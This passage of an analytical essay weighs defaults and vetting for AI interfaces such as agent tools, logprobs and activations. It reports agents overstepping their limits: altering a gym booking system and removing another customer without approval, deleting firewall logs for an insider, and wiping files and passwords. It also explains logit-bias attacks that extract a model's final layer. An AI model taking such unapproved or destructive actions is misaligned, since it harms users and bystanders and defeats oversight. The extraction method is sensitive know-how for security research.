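| As above | $2.40 | $2.53 |
| Easier switch: c = $2, d = 1% | $0.25 | $0.26 |
| Half of users need the interface | $24.00 | $48.00 |
| Attackers persuade 80% of non-needers to switch it on | $2.40 | $12.63 |

When half of all users need the interface, off by default is hard to justify unless the danger is severe, so a coding agent can reasonably edit files from the start. An easy switch strengthens the case for off more than anything else in the table. In the first row, deterred users account for $1.50 of the $2.40, although they are only a tenth of those who need the interface. A provider that wants tools off by default should therefore make the switch easy to find.

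The last row describes the problem with Office's old button. It was very easy to use for people who needed macros, but attackers could talk anyone else into clicking it too. If a share t of the people who don't need the interface turn it on anyway, the off default protects only the rest, and the left side of the formula shrinks to (1 − q)(1 − t)r. The best switch is easy to find for someone looking for it and hard to reach from inside a malicious document. A setting in Codex's configuration file comes closer to this than a prompt in the middle of a task, especially since Anthropic found that users approve nearly all such prompts.

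### Attackers can opt in too

So far the danger has come from somebody other than the user. If the user is the attacker, a self-service switch is no obstacle.

Zhou and colleagues found that research on AI services divides by whether the attacker is a third party or the user. Researchers studying prompt injection assume a harmless user and a malicious third party who controls a web page, file, email or tool response that the model reads. Those studying model stealing assume that the provider is the victim and the attacker is a customer with an account, a budget for queries and, where the API offers them, log probabilities.

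| Interface | Who causes the harm | Who suffers it | Effect of a self-service opt-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | A stranger who plants instructions | The user | Protects those who leave tools off |
| Tools | The model, by misjudging a task | The user or a bystander | Prevents harm only while tools are off |
| Tools | The user | A third party | Almost none |
| Logprobs | A customer copying the model | The provider | Almost none |
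| Internal-state readouts | A customer copying the model | The provider | Almost none |

An AI assistant's actions can harm people other than its user. In a case from August 2026, an assistant altered an Australian gym's booking system so that its user could reserve classes beyond the permitted period, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026). It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo this. The user hadn't explicitly approved either action. An opt-in wouldn't have helped the other customer, who had no say in the assistant's settings.

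The formula leaves out losses to providers and bystanders. To include them, let A be the expected loss per customer from malicious use, and s the share of that loss that the default prevents. The left side becomes (1 − q)r + sA. If A were $100, a default that prevented 10% of that loss would add $10 per customer, more than enough to decide the example above. But someone who plans to copy a model worth many millions of dollars won't give up over a $20 inconvenience, so s is close to zero when customers can opt in themselves. Raising s requires checking customers or denying access altogether.

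For logprobs, r is close to zero too. A customer who doesn't request them receives none and is no worse off because others can request them. Opting in is also easy, since a developer only has to add a parameter to the request. Leaving logprobs off until a customer asks therefore causes almost no inconvenience, but it also provides almost no security.

Within an organisation, the value of a restrictive default depends on who can change it. In another of the Australian Cyber Security Centre's invented examples, a company gives an agent write access across its computers so that it can install updates. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs. A restrictive default would stop this insider if only an administrator could grant the agent more access, even though no one had vetted either person, but it would be useless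 if the insider could grant that access too.

### What a record adds

Supporters of opt-in can reply that it helps catch attackers even when it doesn't stop them. Switching on an interface leaves a record of who did so and when. Opt-in also reduces the number of people whose activity the provider has to watch.

Saltzer and Schroeder made a similar argument for least privilege, the principle that a program or user should have only the access it needs. When fewer programs hold a privilege, investigators have fewer to examine if someone misuses it. Their glossary also defines a "prescript" as a rule that a person must follow before getting access. The rule gives people a moment to consider whether they need the access, which discourages abuse. An opt-in could work the same way if users have to make a decision rather than click by reflex.

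Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a provider has a million honest customers and ten attackers, and that its detection software catches every attacker but also flags 1% of honest customers. If everyone uses the interface, investigators get about 10,000 false alarms. If only the 45,000 honest customers who need it and aren't deterred switch it on, false alarms fall to about 450. Even if all ten attackers switch it on too, roughly one alarm in 46 is real, instead of one in 1,000.

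Refusals can also be evidence that something is wrong. AWS recommends alarms for failed authorisations. If an agent has no permission to send email and tries to, perhaps because it read instructions on a web page, the refusal stops the message and the alarm alerts someone. With email on by default, the same attempt would look like normal use.

However, the record has to survive the attack, so the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise organisations to prevent agents from writing to logs and to require human review before deleting any. If an agent runs on a user's own computer, the provider may have no log at all.

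The monitoring argument is weaker for logprobs. Each request for them includes a parameter, so a provider that follows the UK National Cyber Security Centre's advice to monitor and log queries can already tell which customers use them. A separate account-wide switch would add little, although it could require the customer to state a purpose. The provider would also have to act before the customer had collected enough data, because closing an account doesn't take back what the customer has already copied.

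## The case for on unless the user objects

People who want these interfaces available point to developers who need one and can't get it, or who get it with so many interruptions that it saves no time. Some want the interface to work from the first session, before the user has chosen anything. Others want only a setting they can find and change, which amounts to opt-in.

### Diagnosing a wrong answer

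An essay that O'Reilly republished in 2026 from the Substack newsletter Asimov's Addendum argues that providers make their models less reliable than they need to be by withholding full reasoning traces and most or all token probabilities from developers. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can see all of these, so the essay calls withholding them a policy choice rather than a technical limit.

Suppose a company uses a model to sort customers' emails, and the model labels one of them "refund". The label looks the same whether the model gave "refund" a probability of 0.98 or 0.51, with "complaint" at 0.49. With token probabilities, the company could pass the close cases to staff. A reasoning trace would help it see why a label was wrong. According to the essay, a full trace shows whether the model misunderstood the question, made a faulty step or was unlucky in drawing the last token, and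 a summary hides some of this.

The essay also argues for more control over the answer. Prefilling means writing the opening words yourself and letting the model continue. A developer could use it to prevent a rambling introduction, or to keep the good part of an answer and regenerate the rest. Anthropic allowed prefilling until it released its Claude 4.6 models. Each time the model draws a token, constrained decoding rules out any that would break a chosen format. Most APIs offer it for JSON, a common data format, but the same technique could restrict a model to legal chess moves.

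| Demand | Purpose | Setting it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning at all times | Finding the cause of an error | On by default |
| At least the top 20 logprobs, for the reasoning as well as the answer | Measuring confidence | Available |
| Constrained decoding for any formal grammar | Enforcing a format | Available |
| Prefilling, stopping and branching answers | Correcting part of an answer | Available |

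Only the essay's demand about reasoning requires access to be on by default. The essay acknowledges that most developers use these APIs for simple chat and may not want the complexity, so for its other demands it proposes a separate, more advanced endpoint (another address where programs can send requests). It notes that OpenAI and Google each run two already. Developers would have to choose this endpoint, so the proposal is close to opt-in.

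Leaving logprobs on by default would preserve the probabilities behind a failed request, an advantage the essay doesn't mention. Because the model draws its tokens at random, repeating the request may produce a different answer, so a developer who didn't ask for the probabilities the first time can't recover them. But a developer who knows this can add the parameter to every request. The default would help only those who hadn't thought of it, and everyone else would receive much longer replies.

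Logprobs are also an uneven measure of confidence. A well-calibrated model is right nine times in ten when it gives its answers a probability of 0.9. Sneiderman tested 11 models and found that the average gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from 0.066 for the best model to 0.564 for the worst. With the worst model, the company sorting emails would learn very little from a probability of 0.98. It could discover this by checking the logprobs against emails its staff had already sorted, but it would need access to logprobs. Sneiderman also found that lists of the most likely tokens left out about 100 times more probability in free text than in multiple-choice answers. The top 20 tokens may therefore be enough when the model sorts emails but miss a good deal when it writes them.

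Reasoning traces can mislead too. An interviewee in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) warns that the text isn't necessarily faithful to what happens inside the model, so a developer looking for the faulty step might find the wrong one. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how models' accuracy and commitment to an answer change as they are given more of a trace. Both rose, mainly because of relevant content rather than extra length. A developer could use a similar test to find where an answer goes wrong without trusting the text as an explanation. However, the test requires feeding part of a trace back to a model, and O'Reilly's essay reports that no major provider lets customers write a model's reasoning for it.

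The essay is right that providers could show more. Two of them already send reasoning to the customer's machine in what appears to be encrypted form, according to *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026). Goedecke, in *The whole point of OpenAI's Responses API*, argues that OpenAI built its newer API to help it hide traces. (Goedecke also commented on a draft of the Asimov's Addendum essay, so the two aren't fully independent.)

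But a policy choice can still be a good one. The essay accepts that logprobs and traces make distillation easier, and that prefilling may help attackers, who can write the start of a harmful answer and let the model finish it. It proposes that providers use classifiers to catch these attempts, but classifiers will miss some, and an attacker can choose the advanced endpoint as easily as anyone else.

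The demand for full traces has another drawback. Providers reportedly hide traces partly so that models can reason without censoring themselves, and they probably couldn't preserve that freedom if they treated harmful content in the reasoning as they treat it in the answer, as the essay proposes.

### Checking which model is behind the API

Token probabilities also let customers check on the provider. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found that the probabilities a model can produce follow a pattern specific to that model, which a customer can collect and use as a signature. If later outputs don't fit the signature, the provider has probably changed the model. The same check could expose a company that sells access to someone else's open-weight model in breach of the model's licence.

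Carlini and colleagues treated almost the same leak as an attack that providers should defend against, but Finlayson and colleagues would rather keep it as a feature. They argue that a competitor who learns the size of the hidden state can't use it to fully rebuild the final layer or improve their own model, while customers gain a reason to trust the provider. Removing logit bias would stop the known attacks, but it would also take away a tool customers use to block undesirable tokens.

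This argument depends on the cooperation of the company that customers want to check. A provider that planned to substitute a cheaper model could stop returning logprobs. OpenAI no longer returns them on its newest models and gives no reason in its changelog or guides. The check would be more dependable if a contract or regulator required access. The check can also miss a company that resells an open-weight model, because a little extra training changes the model's signature.

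Accountability requires that somebody outside the company can get logprobs, which an opt-in would achieve. If only auditors request them, a dishonest provider could give auditors the advertised model and everyone else a cheaper one. Having logprobs on by default would in principle make a test look like ordinary use. But Finlayson and colleagues estimate that a customer of a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo would at first need at least 20,000 requests to reconstruct each full set of probabilities, most of them with logit bias, and that traffic would stand out under any default. One customer can also collect a signature and publish it for others.

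### Agents that keep stopping to ask

A better argument for on by default is that it lets coding agents work unattended. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it conceded that users who had to approve each action couldn't start a large task and walk away. Willison (2025), in *Living dangerously with Claude*, calls Claude Code without permission checks "a completely different product". He told it to get a text-recognition model working on unfamiliar hardware, and it succeeded after 40 minutes and three further prompts, while he had breakfast. A customer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three sets of proposed code changes in the morning.

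Developers call this setting "YOLO mode" ("you only live once"). Pulumi's *YOLO Mode Is the Right Default* argues that an agent that asks permission before every command isn't autonomous, and compares it to a slow colleague sharing the keyboard.

Too many prompts may also lead people to drop every safeguard at once. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster, and sometimes went straight to bypassing permissions.

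Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with all checks bypassed. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same as allowing any command. Anthropic also gives a figure of 62%, which combines users who have bypassed all checks with those who have clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The company published these numbers to justify a new default. Some of the bypassed sessions may have run in a sandbox, where skipping prompts is much safer.

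If friction does have this effect, the earlier formula understates the cost of off by default, because it leaves out the extra risk to people who switch an interface on. Let w be the share of them who also remove their other safeguards because of the friction, and x the extra loss each of those people can expect. This adds q(1 − d)wx to the cost of off. In the first invented case, where 5% of users need the interface and 10% of those are deterred, suppose that half of the people who switch it on also remove their other safeguards, at an extra expected loss of $100 each. This adds 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.5 × $100 = $2.25 per user. Off is then better only if r exceeds $4.89, compared with $2.53 before.

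A provider can reduce w without turning everything on. Codex, for example, has separate settings for the prompts and the sandbox, so a user can stop the prompts and keep the sandbox. If the only way to escape the prompts is to remove every limit, some people will do that. The friction argument therefore supports fewer prompts and separate switches more than unrestricted access.

Practitioners' preferences are consistent with this. Of the 107 people who answered the permission questions from Salerno and colleagues, 81.3% were more willing to grant access when its scope was clearly bounded. But 61.7% would never give an agent sensitive data, 56.1% would never give it administrator rights over the machine, and 22.4% refused blanket permission. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers what would make them grant more autonomy. In more than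 half of the responses, developers asked for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. In the same study, autonomy varied more between developers than between kinds of work. Neither sample was representative, but any single default will probably annoy many people.

Even the advocates of YOLO mode want limits. In his talk, Willison also told developers never to use it, because of prompt injection, and concluded that the agent should run in a sandbox. Pulumi wants full autonomy inside an isolated virtual machine that can reach only approved network addresses. The company was promoting a joint workshop with Docker, which makes the sandbox it recommends. Pulumi reports that an agent used by one of its engineers ran a command to delete the user's entire home folder outside the sandbox. A colleague was surprised that auto mode hadn't blocked it.

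Fisher, in *--dangerously-skip-permissions is the only safe mode*, goes further and argues that removing permission prompts makes people safer. He says an engineer who relies on prompts often keeps passwords on the machine that he wouldn't trust the agent with, and will eventually approve the wrong request. Without prompts, the engineer has to give the agent its own restricted accounts.

Nothing forces users to run Claude Code in a container when they turn off its permission prompts. The developer steipete describes in *Claude Code is my computer* how he ran it with all prompts off on an ordinary Mac, although he understood that Anthropic meant the setting for containers with no internet access. He kept hourly backups and had no incidents in two months, but that record is compatible with a daily risk of up to about 5%. A backup can restore a deleted file but can't undo a password leak. Another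 developer, whom Willison quoted in July 2025, gave an agent access to live systems, and it wiped a database password and locked his network.

In *Permissions, Sandboxes, and Autonomous Agents*, the economist paulgp argues that whether YOLO mode is acceptable depends entirely on what the agent can reach, not on how much the user trusts the model. By that reasoning, a provider can turn on file edits and commands by default if it also turns on the sandbox. Access to email, payments or live systems is harder to justify, because a sandbox on the user's machine doesn't limit what an agent can do through an account it is allowed to use. Anthropic's auto mode instead relies on a classifier to limit such actions, but Willison noted that 11% of the dangerous actions in its test would still have got through.

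### What users can get from open-weight models

Users of open-weight models already control every interface. If a closed provider refuses to offer one, some of the work will move to those models, and the refusal may not prevent any harm. O'Reilly's essay makes the related commercial argument that providers could lose developers to cheaper and more open competitors. It attributes the success of DeepSeek R1, an open-weight reasoning model that reached the top of US app stores, largely to its openness. The app-store ranking is weak evidence for this, since people who download a chat app don't get the model's weights or token probabilities. Openness probably mattered more to the researchers who use R1, whom the essay also mentions.

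The argument's strength depends on who would be harmed. Someone who wants an agent to attack a stranger's server can connect an open-weight model to a shell, so refusing shell access to a closed provider's customers prevents only the attacks that the closed model alone could carry out. The argument is fairly convincing here if the two models are about equally capable, but it weakens as the closed model's advantage grows.

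The case for on by default fails when the interface exposes the closed model itself. Logprobs and activations from an open-weight model don't reveal the final layer of GPT-6.2 or help anyone copy that model. But they also can't show how GPT-6.2 behaves, so research on that question can't move to open-weight models.

The argument is no better as a defense of open access to a user's own files and accounts. An open-weight agent can delete a folder or leak a password just as a closed one can, and in 2026 Willison was working on sandboxes to make local models safer to try. Someone who connects a downloaded model to a shell has at least chosen to do so, but a default matters most for people who haven't made that choice.

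Open-weight software also has defaults. Logprobs are opt-in on Hugging Face's TGI, for example, even when the user owns the machine and has nothing to hide. Closed providers could offer the same opt-in without turning logprobs on for everybody. The open-weight argument again supports, at most, making activations available, and O'Reilly doesn't ask for them in the essay.

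## The case for access by vetting, or for no access

Opt-in gives an interface to anyone who asks, including a customer who plans to copy the model or attack someone else. To prevent this, some people argue that the provider should decide how much access to give based on who is asking and why. Others argue that nobody outside the company should have the interface at all.

### Lending a tool and handing over information

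Matching access to the user is known as structured access. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argued for it when AI researchers were mostly debating which models and code to publish. He proposed that developers keep a model on their own servers and let people use it remotely, with access to some parts but not others. OpenAI's GPT-3 was an early example, since both users and application developers needed the company's approval.

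Structured access needs two kinds of control. Controls on use govern who may use a system and for what. A developer who doesn't want a language model to diagnose patients could remove medical text from its training data, or vet users and turn away anyone who wants a diagnosis. Controls on modification and reproduction stop people from altering the model or building their own version. Without them, a user could retrain the model to remove its restrictions.

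Shevlane's argument depends on a difference between information and tools. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT often gave offensive replies, so they published the model without the code for generating text with it. People could then either get nothing out of the model or find substitute code online and get everything. Shevlane concluded that however much or little information a developer releases about such a technology, it can't allow only the good uses. A developer also can't take information back, and recipients can pass it on.

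Closing a customer's account stops further attacks by their agent, but the customer keeps any token probabilities and internal-state readouts they have already received.

Suppose that n people who want to copy a model apply for access, and that each has a probability m of passing the check. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one gets in is

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ.

If 20 such applicants each have a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%. One success may be enough to lose the secret. Vetting for these interfaces therefore has to be very accurate, unless the provider returns something less revealing than the raw numbers. Shevlane suggested such an arrangement, in which academics run interpretability tests on a private model and receive only high-level findings about how it works.

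### Three levels of access for evaluators

In 2023, Bucknall and Trager applied structured access to outside research by studying what access to models researchers need. Charnock and colleagues draw on that work to define three access levels for evaluators who test models for dangerous capabilities. Each level combines access to the model with information about it and time to test it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might fit |
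|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Text and reasoning traces; versions from during training or without safety training; safety filters on or off | System prompt, tools, outline of training data, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | AL1 plus logprobs, control of sampling, fine-tuning on any data, and the safety filters' responses | AL1 plus tool and sampling settings, and how the company ran its own tests | At least 20 business days | A release with a significant jump in capability |
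| AL3 | AL2 plus full access to logits, activations, gradients and safety filters; fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator defines | AL2 plus a detailed breakdown of training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the results |

Even AL1 lets evaluators switch off a commercial product's filters, which ordinary customers can't do. If the product refuses a dangerous request, evaluators can then find out whether the model lacks the ability or a filter is hiding it. But text alone tends to reveal only obvious problems. Fine-tuning at AL2 can bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed, and AL3 lets evaluators look inside the model for behaviour that their prompts miss.

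Activations are harder to get than logprobs under this scheme. AL2 is meant to provide grey-box access, which includes observing activations, but its list of permissions omits them, so an evaluator at that level might not see any. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly feasible for companies today. They wrote that, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model.

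A company can also mix levels of access. Token probabilities can partly make up for a short test period because they reduce the need for repeated sampling. But documents can't replace access to the model's internals when an evaluator is looking for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers.

Charnock and colleagues match their levels to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025. The Code requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time, where "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues equate these standards with AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively, but this is their interpretation, because the Code doesn't specify what access each standard involves.

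The Code is more definite about time, treating at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had far less. For monitoring after release, signatories must give evaluators the model versions with the fewest safety measures, along with their reasoning traces. A signatory that hides full traces from customers would therefore still have to show them to these evaluators. Where the risk and the evaluation method call for it, signatories must also provide the system prompt, training data, test sets and past results. On the paper's reading, they may offer activations to reduce the chance of missing a capability, but don't have to.

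AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, one condition is "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". The access required therefore depends on the question under study. An evaluator measuring how well a model writes code may need only text, while one studying whether it hides its abilities has a case for seeing its activations. AEF-1 also recommends sharing information about training, internal test results and known vulnerabilities, and offering fine-tuning if customers can fine-tune the model.

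Neither document specifies when an evaluator needs a particular method, so a company and an evaluator could both cite the same text and still disagree about whether logprobs are "appropriate" or "sufficient".

### What makes deep access tolerable

Evaluators with deep access could leak a provider's secrets, or take what they learn to a rival that also employs them. The main technical safeguard is to run the evaluator's computations, such as a probe, on the provider's servers and return the results, so that the model's parameters never leave those servers.

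How much the servers return still matters. Charnock and colleagues warn that access to activations and gradients makes it easier to reconstruct parts of a model, so returning a probe's scores is safer than returning the activations used to compute them.

A fixed set of tests, though, limits what an evaluator can discover. Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* that Volkswagen designed cars to meet emissions limits only while regulators were testing them. They want evaluators to explore models and try to break them, which is difficult if the company has chosen every test in advance.

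A secure enclave, which is hardware that hides data even from the machine's operator, could keep the company's model private from the evaluator and the evaluator's tests private from the company. Everyone involved currently has to be online at the same time, and Charnock and colleagues expect such tools will have to become more efficient before companies can rely on them at scale.

Simpler measures are available now. A company can give evaluators accounts that expire automatically, limit each person's access to what their role requires and log everything they do. It can have them sign non-disclosure agreements and keep the most sensitive documents in a reading room on its premises. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, also suggest showing some material to only part of an audit team, or having an AI system summarise it, though the auditors would then have to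 trust the summary. They note that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under controlled terms.

Logs and contracts discourage leaks and help identify who is responsible, but they can't take back information a rival has already learned. They work best when combined with limits on what the servers return.

### How OpenAI vets cybersecurity users

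OpenAI already runs a large vetting programme, Daybreak, which grew out of its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme. The programme reduces the model's refusals on security tasks that are useful to both defenders and attackers, such as showing that a flaw in a program can be exploited. It doesn't unlock logprobs or activations. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) states the principle that "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards."

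As of late November 2026, Daybreak has two tiers. Blue covers common defensive work such as reviewing code and analysing malware. Red covers advanced, authorised security testing and includes specialised cyber models. Adults can apply for Blue as individuals, but OpenAI accepts applications for Red only from businesses and other organisations. On the newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, only Red reduces refusals.

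To get trusted cyber access from OpenAI, individuals must pass a government ID check and other identity checks, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI also considers signals such as the health of the applicant's device. The verification company Persona runs the process. Individuals must also protect their accounts with a physical security key.

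OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a longer process for organisations. They fill in a form and verify their business through Persona, and OpenAI then assesses whether they are eligible and suitable. It may ask about their security skills and planned work. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, requires separate approval, and by default its API accepts requests only from approved network addresses.

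OpenAI combines vetting with opt-in. Even after approval, the extra access stays off until an administrator enables it for particular users or projects, and users of the Codex app must then turn on a switch that is off by default. An API key from another project in the same organisation doesn't carry the permission, which limits what a thief could do with a leaked key.

OpenAI's *Enterprise Trusted Access for Cyber* adds contractual controls. Customers must report suspected misuse of their credentials immediately, and OpenAI can end their access at its sole discretion without a refund. Most customers must also cover third parties' claims arising from such misuse, without the usual limits on liability. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) lists credential theft and attacks on third parties' systems among the activities that remained blocked even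 for vetted users.

OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (3 September 2026) reported thousands of users across 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces, which shows that a provider can vet customers on a large scale. OpenAI didn't give the number of applicants or rejections, so it's unclear how selective the vetting is.

Some vetted users have found real software flaws. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, the EU's cybersecurity agency used OpenAI's models to identify four vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions use, all since fixed. Poland's computer emergency team used the models to help find six in the operating system of MikroTik's routers. If OpenAI had withheld these abilities from everyone, both teams would have needed other tools for this work.

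OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". In August 2026, it disclosed that it had fixed a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual accounts. The fault had probably let in people who hadn't met the requirements. OpenAI could remove their access because Daybreak is a service, but it couldn't have taken back any activations it had already given them.

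According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), some security researchers complain that the restrictions on Blue are too strict and put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed.

### The argument for withholding

Providers seldom argue publicly for giving nobody access, and OpenAI and Google barely explained why they removed logprobs. But the argument for doing so is easy to reconstruct, and parts of it are strong.

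Any route into a model can be abused. An applicant may lie about their plans, a thief may take over an approved account, or an honest evaluator may later work for a competitor. A bug could also open an interface meant for vetted users to everyone else. None of this can happen if the interface doesn't exist. Charnock and colleagues, who favour more access, agree that giving evaluators no access before release minimises both the security risk and the demands on staff.

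A company that offers vetted access has to build the interface, review applicants, monitor the logs and answer evaluators' questions, and it may have few people with the right experience. A longer evaluation may also delay a release. If only a few dozen people want to read activations, the cost per user could be very high.

These costs can be weighed against the benefits. Let N be the number of honest users who pass the check, V the value of each one's access, K the cost of running the scheme and L the loss if a secret gets out. Vetting is better than withholding when

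NV > L[1 − (1 − m)ⁿ] + K.

As an invented example, suppose 100 researchers each produce $100,000 of benefit, the secret is worth $10 million and the vetting scheme costs $2 million. If there are 20 would-be copiers and each has a 5% chance of passing, the expected loss plus the cost of the scheme is about $8.4 million. The benefit is $10 million, so vetting is narrowly better than withholding access. If each copier's chance of passing is 10%, the total rises to $10.8 million and withholding is better.

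| Invented case | Benefit | Expected loss plus running cost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of copiers pass | $10m | $8.4m | Vetting |
| 10% pass | $10m | $10.8m | Withholding |
| 10% pass, but the servers return only scores, so L = $1m | $10m | $2.9m | Vetting |
| 5% pass, counting only the tenth of the benefit that reaches the provider | $1m | $8.4m | Withholding |

In this example, returning results that reveal less helps vetting more than a stricter check would. The last row shows why a provider might withhold an interface that would benefit the public. The provider pays for the scheme and bears the loss from a leak, while much of the benefit of an audit goes to other people. Here, the provider would withhold access even if its check never made a mistake, because the scheme alone costs twice what the provider gains.

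The serious objection to withholding access is that it leaves the company to assess itself. Anderljung and colleagues note that for about fifty years, tobacco companies concealed data showing that their products were harmful. If AI companies allow no access before release, outsiders can test only the released product. By then the public is already exposed to it, and its safeguards may hide what the model can do.

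A company could, however, let a few auditors study activations while withholding them from all its customers. This would limit both the number of people who might leak something and the cost of support, so the case against selling an interface to thousands of customers is much stronger than the case against all outside access.

### Who chooses the auditor

Daybreak works partly because OpenAI has good reasons to choose its users well. The company would suffer if a criminal misused its models, and it benefits when defenders use them successfully. An auditor, however, has to request access from the same company it wants to examine. That company could reject a demanding auditor and cite security, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether that was the real reason.

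Anderljung and colleagues write that whoever controls access has "de-facto veto power" over scrutiny. A company can also influence an audit by choosing and paying the auditor, ruling out some questions, or preventing the auditor from reporting the results. They cite Enron, the energy company whose auditors were not independent of its management and failed to report continuing fraud.

Terms that suit a security product may be unacceptable in an audit. OpenAI can end a Daybreak customer's access at its sole discretion, which lets it act quickly against misuse. The same term in an auditor's contract would let a company stop an investigation that was going badly for the company.

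Brundage and colleagues found that developers usually grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor publishes. To limit this influence, the paper proposes that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard terms prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and that people wait before moving between auditors and the companies they audit. It also proposes an oversight body that could revoke auditors' accreditation. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain from more auditing, but the proposed rules would restrict those organisations too.

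Even an independent auditor with access to activations would have to take some of the company's claims on trust. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, and an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest. They consider the top two levels infeasible for now.

In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that frontier developers regularly engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. If this became law, every frontier developer would need an evaluator. But a developer that still did the hiring could choose the most lenient of those who qualified.

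Embedded evaluators would work inside a company and observe its processes over time. This could suit AI systems because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, they change so often that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. An embedded evaluator could notice when a new model version made an earlier result out of date. But the arrangement does little to make evaluators independent if the company can end the placement, refuse access to a model's activations or block publication of the findings.

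Someone other than the provider could do the vetting. Shevlane noted that developers could leave decisions about access to other organisations, or governments could regulate them. Anderljung and colleagues suggest a research API that a third party might manage, such as the US National AI Research Resource, and recommend having several independent teams try to expose flaws in the same model. The provider could still run the computations and keep the parameters while another body decided who got access. Providers would have reason to resist, since a mistake by that body could reveal a secret they wanted to withhold.

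## Does hiding token probabilities protect a model?

A provider might stop returning logprobs to protect the model's parameters, its abilities, or the hidden instructions that a developer adds to each conversation. These cases need separate answers because a competitor can copy abilities by distillation without learning any parameters, and a thief who learns some parameters may not gain any abilities from them. Hidden instructions usually belong to a developer, so a leak mainly harms the developer rather than the provider.

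### Why a model's outputs reveal its last layer

The logits can't all vary independently, because the matrix W computes one for every token in the vocabulary from a hidden state of only h numbers.

In the "She fed the" example, suppose the hidden state were a single number, and W multiplied it by 2 for "cat", by 1 for "dog" and by 0 for "fish". A hidden state of 1 gives the logits 2, 1 and 0, as before, and a hidden state of 3 gives 6, 3 and 0. For any prompt, the logit for "dog" is half the logit for "cat" and the logit for "fish" is 0, so every possible output lies on one line in a three-dimensional space, and one output is enough to find that line.

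If the hidden state had two numbers, the outputs would lie on a plane, and two outputs would normally be enough to find it. With h numbers, the outputs lie in a space of at most h dimensions, so mathematicians call the logits "low-rank". Finlayson and colleagues prove that the probabilities softmax computes from the logits have the same restriction.

An attacker who doesn't know h can work it out from the logits. Carlini and colleagues send many random prompts and put all the logits for each prompt in one row of a table. Each of the first h rows adds new information, but every later row is a weighted sum of earlier ones. Rounding errors make this only approximately true, so they compute the table's singular values, which measure how much the rows vary in each independent direction, and count how many come before a sudden drop. For five of the six open-weight models they tested, the result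 was within one of the true value. The exception was GPT-2 Small, whose hidden state has 768 numbers. The method gave 757, and they found that the model does use only 757 dimensions.

The same calculation recovers W only in the form W · G, where G is an unknown h × h matrix. Someone could replace W with W · G, undo the change in the hidden state, and get identical logits, so this calculation can't show which version the provider uses. Carlini and colleagues prove that, for standard model designs, nobody can recover W exactly from logits alone. They found a way to narrow G down to a rotation or reflection, which worked on a model with 14 million parameters but takes too much computation for large ones.

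The last layer, W, is a small part of a large model. In LLaMA 7B, it has 32,000 × 4,096 entries, or about 131 million, roughly 2% of the model's parameters. In LLaMA 65B, it is about 0.4%. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the attack to deeper layers, because those layers aren't linear, and no immediate practical consequence of learning the last one. But learning it does reveal the model's width, which is a clue to its total size, and might help with other attacks.

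### How logit bias exposed the hidden scores

OpenAI's API returned only the top five logprobs, but it also let callers change the scores with logit bias. Together these were enough.

Suppose a caller can see only the top two tokens, "cat" and "dog", and wants the score of "fish". The caller adds 5 to the logit of "fish". The API now returns a logprob of −0.07 for "fish" and −3.07 for "cat". The gap between them is 3, and subtracting the bias of 5 shows that the original logit of "fish" was 2 below that of "cat". In general,

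zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B,

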